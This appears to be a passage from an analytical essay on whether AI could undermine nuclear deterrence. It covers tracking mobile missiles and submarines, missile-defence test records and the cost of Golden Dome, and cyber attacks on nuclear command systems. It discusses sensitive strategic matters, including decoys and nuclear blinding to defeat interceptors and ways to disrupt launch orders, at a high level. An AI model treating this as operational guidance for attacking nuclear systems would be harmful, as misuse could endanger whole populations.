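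In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) later examined radar together with other sensors and argued that scholars had tacitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. How well crews would operate them is probably the main source of his disagreement with optimists about counterforce. Long and Green's evidence comes from patient observation of routine behaviour, which a crew can change if it expects to be watched.

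AI's most obvious use here is to put all these clues together quickly. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes how AI can combine radar and optical images so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. AI might also recognise a dummy truck from small differences in how it drives or how its crew behaves, or plan routes for drones through gaps in air defences. It matters a great deal who the defender is. Long and Green thought that American stealth drones could track mobile missiles in countries with weak air defences, such as North Korea and Pakistan, but would have to avoid the best-defended parts of Russia and China. (One such drone came down in Iran in 2011.)

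Larger countries can also offset better tracking by building more missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and warned that this would lead to arms races.

### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find than trucks, but they are much slower. An hour after an attacker loses contact, a boat moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of 314 km². After a day, that area grows to about 181,000 km². Pimpale gives 2.25 miles (3.6 km) as the distance at which a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern missile submarine. The attacker would therefore need about 8 of these weapons to cover the area after an hour and about 4,400 after a day, which is more than the American stockpile. If the attacker tracked the boat until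 launching an ICBM at it, two would be enough. The attacker therefore has to stay in contact with every boat, or find all of them again within the same hour or so.

Few missile submarines are at sea at any one time, but even one that survives an attack could retaliate with dozens of warheads. Suppose eight American submarines are on patrol and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. There is about a one in three chance that at least one survives, with 80 to 100 warheads on board. Against the single boat Britain has on patrol, the same attacker would have a 5 percent chance of failing and facing about 40 warheads.

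#### What the United States managed in the Cold War

The US Navy once came close to tracking Soviet submarines as well as an attacker would need to. Early Soviet submarines had short-range missiles, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. According to Long and Green, the navy used microphones on the seabed to detect them through a layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. Once the navy knew roughly where a Soviet boat was, an American submarine went to find and follow it, sometimes for its whole patrol. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970.

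In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in protected waters near home. These "bastions" were too shallow for the long-distance sound channel. The US Navy responded with ships towing long arrays of microphones, and the United States reportedly tapped Soviet military cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said of the Soviet submarines, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

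This shows that analysts who called submarines untrackable were wrong about the Soviet fleet, at least for long periods. It is weaker evidence about today's fleets. Jeremiah was describing what he felt confident he could do, and nobody ever tried to sink all the boats at once. Submarines have also become quieter since then. Pimpale quotes a retired senior naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding China's missile submarines at the start of a crisis, even though analysts generally consider them noisier than Russia's.

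#### What new sensors could add

Ocean noise hides a quiet submarine from listening devices, however good the microphone is. Better software can remove some of that noise, but Pimpale expects submarines to keep their advantage if nothing else changes. Active sonar sends out sound and detects the echo, so it can find a silent boat, but its range is perhaps 50 to 100 km and it reveals the searching ship's position. Even with a range of 100 km, covering the whole ocean at once would take more than 11,000 sonars. A bastion, the protected waters where a state keeps its missile submarines, is much smaller, but the defender's navy is there to chase searchers away.

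A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector needs to be eight times as sensitive to work twice as far away. Ordinary instruments work at a few hundred metres. Pimpale says China developed a superconducting detector in 2017 that could reach 6 km. Reaching 60 km would require a detector a thousand times as sensitive as that, so magnetic detectors are mainly useful once the attacker knows roughly where to look.

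Radar satellites could search much larger areas. Pimpale points to research showing that a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar can detect in certain conditions. He says a large constellation could then watch the oceans in any weather. Radar can image the surface in any weather, but it can find a submarine this way only when there is a detectable wake. In his longer assessment, Pimpale acknowledges that the method works best on submarines that are shallow or moving fast, and that they can avoid it by going deeper and slower. Missile submarines on patrol have little reason to move fast. They do have to come fairly close to the surface, or trail an antenna there, to receive most radio orders, which might give a radar satellite brief chances to detect them.

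Lasers can detect a submarine without relying on its wake. A satellite shines a pulse of light into the sea and looks for a reflection that returns early because it has bounced off a hull. Pimpale puts the depth limit at 200 metres, which covers typical patrol depths, and says China is working on reaching 500. But water quickly absorbs and scatters light. If 97 percent of the light gets through each metre of very clear water, a pulse that travels down 200 metres and back returns with about five millionths of its strength, before any other losses. From 500 metres, the returning light would be almost 100 million times weaker still. In murkier water that lets through 90 percent per metre, even the 200-metre pulse would return with less than a billionth of a billionth of its strength. The 200-metre figure is therefore believable for clear ocean at best, and Chinese and Russian submarines often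 patrol near coasts, where the water tends to be murkier. Clouds and sea ice also block the laser altogether. Pimpale says an attacker can wait for a clear day, but it would need clear skies over every submarine at once.

Pimpale also mentions neutrinos, particles emitted by a submarine's reactor that no shielding can stop. Detectors usually have to be enormous because nearly all neutrinos pass through them. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with only 3 kg of material, and by some speculative physics that might make detectors far smaller. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of distance, so a detector that works 20 metres from a reactor would receive 100 million times fewer at 200 km.

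#### Combining the clues

None of these sensors would make the sea transparent alone, and Pimpale's case rests on AI combining them. If each sensor gives a false alarm in one patch of sea out of 100, one sensor scanning a million patches produces about 10,000 false alarms. With three sensors that err independently, an attacker that searches only where all three agree should get about one. But this rule also misses more submarines. If each sensor has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real submarine, all three detect it only one time in eight. Better software can combine the readings more effectively than this rule does, but it cannot recover a signal that none of the sensors received.

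Once the attacker has found a boat, an underwater drone could follow it. Drones are cheaper than submarines and attract less attention, and AI would help them navigate and decide what to do when they lose contact. Powering them is harder. A British boat that spends 150 days on patrol at 10 km/h covers 36,000 km, and the drone would have to go just as far or hand over to another drone without losing the boat. Diesel engines have the range but are noisy. Small nuclear power sources might solve this, according to Pimpale, though they would take a year or more to develop. The defender can also send its submarine past friendly ships and microphones to expose anything following it, which the Soviet navy called "delousing".

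Tom Stefanick assessed many of the emerging technologies for finding, attacking and protecting missile submarines in a 2025 study. According to Pimpale, Stefanick expects both sides to change their methods over the next 20 years, with the side protecting the submarines benefiting more. Lieber and Press think better sensors, data analysis and drones favour the hunter, but Pimpale notes that they do not analyse these technologies in depth. Pimpale's own objection to Stefanick is that a country with a large AI lead might get many years ahead of its rival, so the two sides would not have the same tools. He estimates that a new class of submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did most of the design, while surveillance satellites might take only a year or two. This objection is reasonable for hardware, but the defender can change patrol routes or dive deeper without building anything,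 and it needs to keep only one submarine hidden.

### The tenfold cut in costs

Many of these systems are possible in principle but too expensive to build at the necessary scale. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. One engineer with AI agents would do the work of many, and the savings would apply to satellites, drones and missiles.

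Pimpale's evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American rocket launch companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales, legal work and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to delivering what they sell, including technicians, production engineers, materials and parts. Pimpale regards most of the first two categories, and some of the third, as mental work that AI could do.

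These shares alone do not account for his tenfold saving. Even if AI cut research and administration costs to zero, 31 to 51 percent of the original costs would remain, a saving of between twofold and just over threefold. To reach tenfold, the cost of making and delivering the product would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. And some research spending goes on propellant, hardware and test sites, which AI cannot replace.

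Pimpale's best reply is that the companies' suppliers also employ engineers. A star tracker, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, spread over few units. If AI made every supplier's work cheaper, a tenfold saving on some products would be possible. That saving would be harder to achieve on mass-produced goods, because development adds little to the cost of each unit.

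The two companies are also doubtful stand-ins for weapons makers. Companies developing new rockets may spend an unusually large share of their money on research, and they do not make nuclear warheads. Pimpale expects even larger savings in defence because it involves so much paperwork and so many security clearances. He may be right, but only if governments let AI do the work and drop some of the checks. He also cites a 2021 measure that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. That measure is of the overlap between AI's abilities and the work people do, so it can't be used to predict how much the price of a satellite will fall. Pimpale acknowledges elsewhere that much manufacturing knowledge is unwritten, and that AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

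Even a tenfold saving would not settle the contest between finding and hiding. It would cut the cost of MacDonald's radar system from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States could easily afford. But his doubts also concerned cheap countermeasures, which would still work. If a dummy truck costs $1 million and the missile needed to destroy it costs $10 million, a tenfold saving on the missile makes the two costs equal. An attacker that needs five missiles because the dummy keeps moving would still spend five times as much as the defender.

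### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale avoids much of the problem by assuming an attack "out of the blue". In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons at known locations and their bombers at their bases. The attacker can then destroy the trucks along with the silos, and has to find only the few submarines at sea.

Such an attack would need months of preparation by several branches of the armed forces. In Lieber and Press's 2006 plan, American submarines stay at sea past their return dates while others leave on schedule, so that the force at sea grows without an obvious alert. The United States would also have to prepare its bombers and refuelling aircraft. Pimpale doubts that Russia would miss all this, since its satellites can see the airfields. The Soviet Union once ran an intelligence operation, RYAN, to look for subtle signs of a coming first strike. Russia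 and China still have reason to look for such signs. Both appear to consider themselves vulnerable to American pre-emption, according to a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

Pimpale's scheme relies on missile defences to stop whatever survives the first strike, but he admits that nobody could hide large fields of interceptors or a constellation of them in orbit. A rival that saw them being deployed would have good reason to raise its alert level before they were finished. The attacker could disguise some of its sensors as ordinary communications satellites, but the disguise would have to survive years of spying.

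An attacker is also least likely to achieve surprise in a serious crisis, when it would be most tempted to strike. By then the trucks would probably have left their garrisons, and more submarines would be at sea. A worried defender could also keep some launchers out all the time, which Pimpale expects if submarines come to look vulnerable. This would wear out trucks and crews, but the defender would not need many trucks. With the illustrative numbers used above, an attacker would have to set aside about 440 warheads for ten trucks roaming open country, even if it knew where each truck was when it launched its ICBMs.

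## Shooting down the missiles that survive

An attacker that cannot destroy every launcher may still hope to shoot down the missiles fired from the rest. If a strike destroys 95 of a rival's 100 warheads and a defence stops four of the remaining five, only one warhead lands. How realistic this is depends on how well interceptors work against ICBMs.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

An ICBM launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Its study group of physicists and engineers asked whether the United States could, within 15 years, stop one North Korean ICBM or ten launched in quick succession.

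The boost phase, while the engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. The exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit stops them all. But an interceptor based on the ground, a ship or an aircraft typically has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point and less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Missile fields deep inside Russia or China are too far from the border for that, so only interceptors in orbit could reach those missiles in time. Newer missiles also burn out sooner. North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, but its solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170.

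In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may give the defender time for more than one attempt to shoot it down. But without air resistance, a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can release dozens of metal-coated balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. It can also break up the missile's last stage to create debris that looks like a warhead on radar. The defender then has to shoot at everything that might be a warhead or risk ignoring the real one.

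The attacker can also blind the defender's sensors by setting off a nuclear weapon in space. The American Physical Society gives the example of a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km, which would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across. Long-range radars could not track warheads through it. The society thinks North Korea could do this, and that such an explosion might defeat any midcourse defence now planned.

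The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere and lasts a minute at most. Air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor must therefore be very close to the place it defends, so a battery can protect a city or military base but not a country.

Salvos, in which an attacker launches many missiles almost at once, make interception harder in every phase of flight. They use up ground-based interceptors. In orbit, few interceptors are in range of a launch site at any moment, and others take about 200 seconds to replace them. A constellation just large enough to stop one missile could therefore stop ten launched five minutes apart, but not ten launched together.

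### Rockets, regional missiles and ICBMs

Israel's successes in missile defence do not prove that a defence against ICBMs is feasible, though people sometimes argue that they do. The weapons Israel has intercepted are very different from ICBMs, as these American Physical Society figures show.

| Weapon | Distance | Speed | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets that Israel's Iron Dome was built to stop | 7–70 km | about 1 km/s | about 10 kg of explosive |
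| Iranian missiles fired at Israel in April 2024 | about 1,000 km | about 3 km/s | conventional |
| ICBM from North Korea | 10,000 km or more | over 7 km/s | nuclear |

In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. Roughly half failed on their own. About ten of the remaining 60 or so hit their targets, and perhaps another ten landed too far away for observers to count. The American Physical Society infers that Israel and the United States, which had advance warning from Iran and help from three other countries, intercepted 60 to 80 percent. That was a success against conventional warheads aimed at air bases, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads to cities, the same performance would have meant ten to twenty nuclear explosions.

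Israel and Iran fought again for 12 days in June 2025. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the public assessment for fiscal year 2025 from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), covers that war. American destroyers engaged Iranian missiles heading for Israel. THAAD, an American system that protects areas about the size of a military base, also took part. The shorter-range Patriot system "showed some capability" in defending Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, against an Iranian salvo. DOT&E published no interception rates and left further detail to a classified report. It also lacks the US Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine.

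Wars like these also use up interceptors that armies cannot quickly replace. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) counts only eight American THAAD batteries and 15 Patriot battalions. In August 2026, two months after further Iranian and Houthi attacks, the news site Defense One reported that experts were warning that the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China.

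The fighting with Iran shows that regional defences can stop a good share of conventional missiles. It offers little evidence about stopping ICBMs, which are faster and can use decoys in space for most of their flight. It still matters for American plans, because the first Trump administration wanted upgraded THAAD interceptors and the navy's SM-3 to serve as a backup against ICBMs, and a leading state that had just fought a long conventional war might have few of either left.

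### The test record of the American system

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system that protects the continental United States from ICBMs. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into an incoming warhead and destroys it by the force of the collision.

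The American Physical Society's figures for the system's intercept tests since 1999 are:

| Tests | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to intercept a target | 20 |
| Hits | 11 (55%) |
| Tests against a target of ICBM range | 2 |
| Tests in which more than one interceptor was fired | 1 |
| Tests against several attacking missiles at once | 0 |
| Tests with complex countermeasures, as of 2021 | 0 |

Even the 55 percent comes from tests under favourable conditions. In every successful test, the agency chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. Any decoys in the tests were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. CSIS notes that in the first successful test, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target.

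One of the two tests against an ICBM-range target took place in March 2019. Two interceptors launched from California about 50 seconds apart, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. The first destroyed the mock warhead. The second found no other warhead in the debris and hit the most dangerous-looking object that remained. The test was more demanding than the earlier ones but still involved only one attacking missile.

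The most recent interception was in December 2023, against an intermediate-range target dropped from a cargo plane. Roaten reports in *US MDA performs first intercept test with selected stage booster upgrade* that the interceptor released its kill vehicle after two rocket stages instead of three. This lets it hit warheads closer to its launch site, which could give the crew time to check the result and fire again. In June 2025 the system tracked an ICBM-like target with a new radar in Alaska but only simulated the interception.

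DOT&E concludes that GMD can defend the United States against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures" if all its sensors are working. The assessment covers missiles with ranges above 3,000 km, a much lower threshold than the 5,500 km that defines an ICBM.

DOT&E also has serious complaints about the tests. Rivals are developing new missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, can build realistic targets and computer models of them. The agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new feature rather than to recreate a plausible attack, and the tests include too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and numbers of missiles. In 2024 the agency stopped paying for a simulation of the whole system, which DOT&E says is necessary to fully assess how well the system works. Nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against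 cyberattack in realistic conditions.

The Missile Defense Agency has made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in 15 years, and cancelled one redesign in 2019 after its cost tripled. The replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, was originally due in service in 2028, but the agency now plans only a flight test in 2029, after an 18-month delay over motor problems (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, opened a factory for the interceptor in June 2026, and one of the interceptor's motors passed a ground test in August. Each interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so it could attack several objects, but the Pentagon expects to deploy only about 20 interceptors, at more than half a billion dollars each.

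### How many warheads 44 interceptors could stop

If each interceptor hits with probability h and failures are independent, then k interceptors stop one warhead with probability

1 − (1 − h)^k

If each interceptor has an independent 55 percent chance of success, the rate in tests, four interceptors stop a warhead about 96 percent of the time. The full force of 44 can fire four interceptors at each of 11 warheads, with about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. The American Physical Society says crews would fire four or five interceptors at each object. With five, they could cover only eight warheads but would stop all eight about 86 percent of the time.

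Those inputs are still current because the number of interceptors and the test record have not changed since 2023. But 20 tests are too few to establish the hit rate. Eleven hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). The chance of stopping all 11 warheads is about 7 percent at the bottom of that range and 97 percent at the top.

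The assumption that interceptors miss independently is even shakier, because they may all share a design flaw, or the sensors may send all four to the same decoy. The next table keeps the 55 percent hit rate, except in the third row, where a hidden flaw may disable everything.

| How the interceptors fail | All 11 warheads stopped | All 11 get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | practically 0 |
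| The four aimed at each warhead all hit or all miss | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 20% chance that a hidden flaw disables all 44, otherwise independently | 50% | 20% |
| All 44 hit or all 44 miss | 55% | 45% |

In the second row, firing four interceptors instead of one doesn't help, because if one chases a decoy, the other three do too. The third row may be closest to what a president would face. The system probably works about as well as it did in tests, but there is some chance that a real attack will expose a problem that no test revealed.

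Decoys greatly weaken the defense even if every interceptor works as intended. If each of the 11 missiles also releases three perfect decoys, the defender sees 44 objects and has one interceptor for each. About five warheads get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 11 falls to about one in 700.

Missile defense has much better prospects after a successful first strike. If only five single-warhead missiles survive and use no decoys, the United States can fire eight interceptors at each and has a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a surviving submarine like Britain's, with about 40 warheads, could launch nearly one warhead for every American interceptor, and about 18 would get through.

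The navy could add to the total. Its newest SM-3 interceptor destroyed an ICBM-range target in November 2020, although the conditions were highly favourable and the ship had to move to a better position. The American Physical Society expects the United States to have more interceptors than China would have missiles left after an American first strike. That gives China a reason to build more missiles, because its planners can't assume the SM-3 will fail, even though decoys can fool it as easily as they can fool GMD. An American president considering a first strike would still have to allow for that failure.

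### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, which his administration soon named Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part is a layer of interceptors in orbit that would attack missiles in the boost phase. Trump wants the system running before he leaves office in January 2029.

In May 2025 President Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised this to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives about $1.2 trillion for a system that matches the president's order. The official figure covers about ten years and the CBO's covers 20, but the longer period does not explain most of the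 gap, because just over $1 trillion of the CBO's total is for acquisition. The Pentagon has not published its design, so the two estimates may also be for different systems.

The Congressional Budget Office's version of Golden Dome has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which account for more than 60 percent of the total cost. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, they could engage only ten missiles at a time. That comes to over $70 billion in interceptors for each missile they could engage at once. The office thinks the whole system, including its ground-based layers, could fully engage an attack by a country like North Korea but would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack from a peer.

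#### Why it takes so many

An interceptor in low orbit spends nearly all its time too far from any given launch site to intercept a missile fired from it. The American Physical Society calculated how many interceptors the United States would need to always have one within reach of each North Korean missile.

| Attack | Launch interceptors at once | Allow 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
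| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 requires four times as many interceptors as the Hwasong-15 because they have less time to reach it. If the defender launches with no delay for a decision, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 120 to reach a Hwasong-18. Because the interceptor spends part of that time getting up to speed, it can reach only about half as far against the Hwasong-18 and so covers about a quarter of the area.

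These figures are minimums because they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and no countermeasures, and they leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 780 interceptors per missile falls between the American Physical Society's figures for the two kinds of missile, which is some reassurance that both sources are roughly right.

Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the study, is research director for global security at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that criticises missile defence. The American Physical Society also draws on her 2016 work on GMD, which described how the government rushed prototypes into service to meet a 2004 deadline. The Union's *Golden Dome* makes a similar complaint about political deadlines, and estimates that building and launching enough interceptors to stop ten solid-fuel missiles would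 cost about $1 trillion.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, with upfront costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Their cost estimate is lower than some others, but they still oppose the idea because Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. For example, an enemy could destroy interceptors with anti-satellite weapons and then launch its missiles through the gap.

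The Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier edition of the American Physical Society's study in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Atlantic Council, a think tank that supports Golden Dome, says the United States could already build a layered defence that includes interceptors in space. Much of this disagreement is about what the defence is for. The American Physical Society says protection becomes decisive only when it is nearly perfect, since one warhead can destroy a city. The Atlantic Council also wants to protect America's ability to retaliate, which an imperfect defence could support by saving some missile silos. A state planning to disarm its rival needs a defence much closer to the American Physical Society's standard.

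Tests of Golden Dome have barely begun. The first two large ones checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in New Mexico in June, and officials have released few other details. Further tests depend on money that Congress has yet to approve. Guetlein told Congress in April that the technology exists, but he did not know whether it would work at scale and at an affordable price. He said the Pentagon would not produce the interceptors if it could not make them affordable, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

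### What AI could change

#### Telling warheads from decoys

Software could help most with decoys, because the sensors already collect more information than the system can use. A balloon with a warhead inside may warm up or wobble slightly differently from an empty one. An AI system could look for such differences in 20 minutes of radar and infrared data. On the kill vehicle itself, it would have less data, because the vehicle's sensor detects the objects as points of light from about a minute before impact and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

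The attacker can make every balloon different, so that no single appearance reveals the warhead. It can also test some kinds of balloon indoors, where foreign sensors can't observe them. An AI trained on the wrong decoys might misidentify the warhead with high confidence, and DOT&E's complaints about the Pentagon's models suggest that good training data would be hard to get. A leading state could get some of this data by spying on its rival's missile laboratories.

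Suppose again that 11 missiles release three decoys each, and that AI correctly dismisses two-thirds of the decoys. The defender can then fire two interceptors at each remaining object, and its chance of stopping every warhead rises from one in 700 to about 8 percent. If AI dismisses every decoy, the chance returns to 63 percent. But if AI also has a 5 percent chance of mistaking each real warhead for a decoy, the chance of stopping them all drops to 36 percent. Better discrimination would therefore, at best, undo the effect of the decoys. Reliably stopping more than a handful of warheads would also take more or better interceptors.

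#### Saving seconds

AI could also reduce the number of interceptors needed in orbit. Against ten Hwasong-18s, removing the 30 seconds allowed for a decision cuts the constellation from 36,000 interceptors to 16,000. AI could probably shorten the 15 seconds that the American Physical Society allows for working out where to aim. If it saved all 15, each interceptor could reach farther, and the number needed would fall by about another quarter. But sensors would still need about 30 seconds to detect the launch.

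At this speed, no human would have time to check for mistakes. An interceptor fired at a North Korean missile, or at something that looked like one, could come down in China or Russia. A government might accept that risk while expecting retaliation in a war it had started, but leaving the system to fire without human checks for years would be reckless.

#### The cost-exchange ratio

A missile defence that works in every test can still cost far more than the missiles it stops. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on weapons. The American Physical Society (APS) estimates that the 5,500 orbital interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. It estimates that an additional ICBM costs about $20 million. The defender would therefore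 spend 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker, which the APS rounds to 1,000.

These costs date from 2012, and launching a satellite has since become far cheaper. The American Physical Society says such savings could cut the cost of orbital interceptors by a factor of ten or more, though it doubts that a military programme could achieve them without losing reliability. Pimpale estimates that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which might cut the cost by another factor of ten if the two savings do not overlap. The table shows how these savings would change the ratio, assuming 30 seconds to decide and no savings for the attacker.

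| Cost of an orbital interceptor | Against Hwasong-15s | Against Hwasong-18s |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 assumptions | 500–900 to 1 | 3,300–5,900 to 1 |
| Ten times cheaper | 50–90 to 1 | 330–590 to 1 |
| A hundred times cheaper | 5–9 to 1 | 33–59 to 1 |

Switching from liquid to solid fuel therefore cancels most of a tenfold saving. The figures somewhat overstate the defender's relative cost, because $20 million buys a missile but probably not its warhead and launcher. If including them raised the attacker's cost to $100 million, all the ratios would be one-fifth as large.

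Whether a bad cost ratio matters depends on how rich the two sides are. The United States is so much richer than North Korea that it could afford to spend far more on interceptors than North Korea spends on missiles. Nobody could do that against a rival of similar wealth, such as China. A leading state that used AI to outgrow its rival tenfold could afford a ratio of 5 or 9 to 1, but that growth would take years.

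The cost ratio is better for ground-based interceptors but still poor. A current GMD interceptor costs about $70 million, so four cost $280 million, or 14 times as much as the missile. Four of the new interceptors would cost more than $2 billion. Making the new ones ten times cheaper would bring the ratio down to about 10 to 1, but the defender would also have to spend $200 million shooting at every convincing decoy balloon.

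#### Cheap interceptors around cities

Cheap production might help more in the terminal phase, since light decoys no longer work there. Suppose a leading state wants to protect 50 cities against five surviving warheads by firing four interceptors at each warhead. It does not know which city the enemy will target, so it needs 20 interceptors at every city, or 1,000 in all. If each interceptor cost $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $10 billion, which a rich country could easily afford. If 40 warheads survived, the state would need 8,000 interceptors, which would cost $80 billion.

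The main doubt is whether such interceptors would work. Nobody has tested THAAD against ICBM warheads, and the American Physical Society says THAAD would need a much faster interceptor with twice the range. Once the air has stripped away the decoys, the crew has about ten seconds left, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere could blind the system's sensors before the next warhead arrives. If interceptors defended fifty cities, the enemy could also aim at a different one or send a bomb by ship.

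## Cyber operations against warning and command systems

A missile that survives an attack and could get past interceptors is still useless unless someone orders its launch and the order arrives. An attacker might therefore target NC3, the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Much of NC3 now runs on computers, and AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks.

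### From warning to launch

NC3 has to do five things in sequence. Sensors detect an attack, analysts assess whether it is real, leaders decide how to respond, communications links transmit their order, and crews check the order and launch. A state that relies on launch on warning has to finish all of this before the enemy's warheads land.

Suppose ICBMs take 30 minutes to arrive. The Pentagon estimates that China needs 4 minutes to detect them and alert the command centre, and Pimpale gives 15 minutes as the minimum for assessing the attack and deciding how to respond. If transmitting the order and launching take another 5 minutes (an assumed figure), the defender's missiles leave their silos 6 minutes before the ICBMs arrive. A state with a submarine at sea can take days over the same steps.

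An attack on NC3 can have four different aims.

| Aim | Step it disrupts | What the attacker has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Blind the sensors | Detecting | Keep them blind until the warheads land |
| Delay the decision | Assessing and deciding | Make leaders doubt what they see for some minutes |
| Block the order | Transmitting | Cut every route to every surviving launcher |
| Sabotage the missiles | Launching | Reach the missiles or their parts long before a crisis |

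Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the damage an attack does depends on the network's structure. Modern sensors are numerous, so disabling one makes little difference, and varied, so each type needs its own method of attack. But their data flow into a few large processing centres. Cutting the power to one of these centres would probably gain the attacker very little time, because it should have generators and manual backups. Schneider worries more about false data, which could make operators distrust everything on their screens.

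Command posts are the most tempting targets because there are few of them and few links between them. States accept this weakness because they want few people to be able to order a nuclear launch. Schneider also considers command posts the hardest targets to reach.

Backups help most when they can't all fail for the same reason. If a submarine can receive orders by five independent routes, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one, the attacker has a 59 percent chance of blocking all five (0.9^5). If all five depend on the same software, that chance could be as high as 90 percent.

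### The public record

The United States apparently planned to disrupt Soviet nuclear command, control and communications during the Cold War. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2016) describes a secret American programme named CANOPY WING. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, it included jamming communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give Soviet forces false orders. The details are sketchy. Gartzke and Lindsay think any such plan would have accompanied a strike on the Soviet nuclear forces, because "a blinded adversary would eventually see again".

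Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, is the best-known case of physical sabotage by computer code. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. The malware got in even though the plant's control system had no internet connection. But Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. It also had many chances to do damage because the plant ran the same process every day, whereas a missile may fly only once.

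The known case closest to sabotage of a nuclear arsenal is an American effort against North Korean missile tests. The *New York Times* reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the tests. Many missiles then failed, including seven of the eight Musudan medium-range missiles that North Korea tested in 2016. Sceptics replied that new missiles often fail because of bad design or manufacturing.

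The failures alone cannot settle the dispute. If a Musudan would have failed half the time without sabotage, there was only about a 4 percent chance of seven or more failures in eight tests. If it would have failed three-quarters of the time, the chance was 37 percent. Nobody outside the programme knows which failure rate is closer to the truth. North Korea successfully tested ICBMs later in 2017, so any sabotage did not stop it for long.

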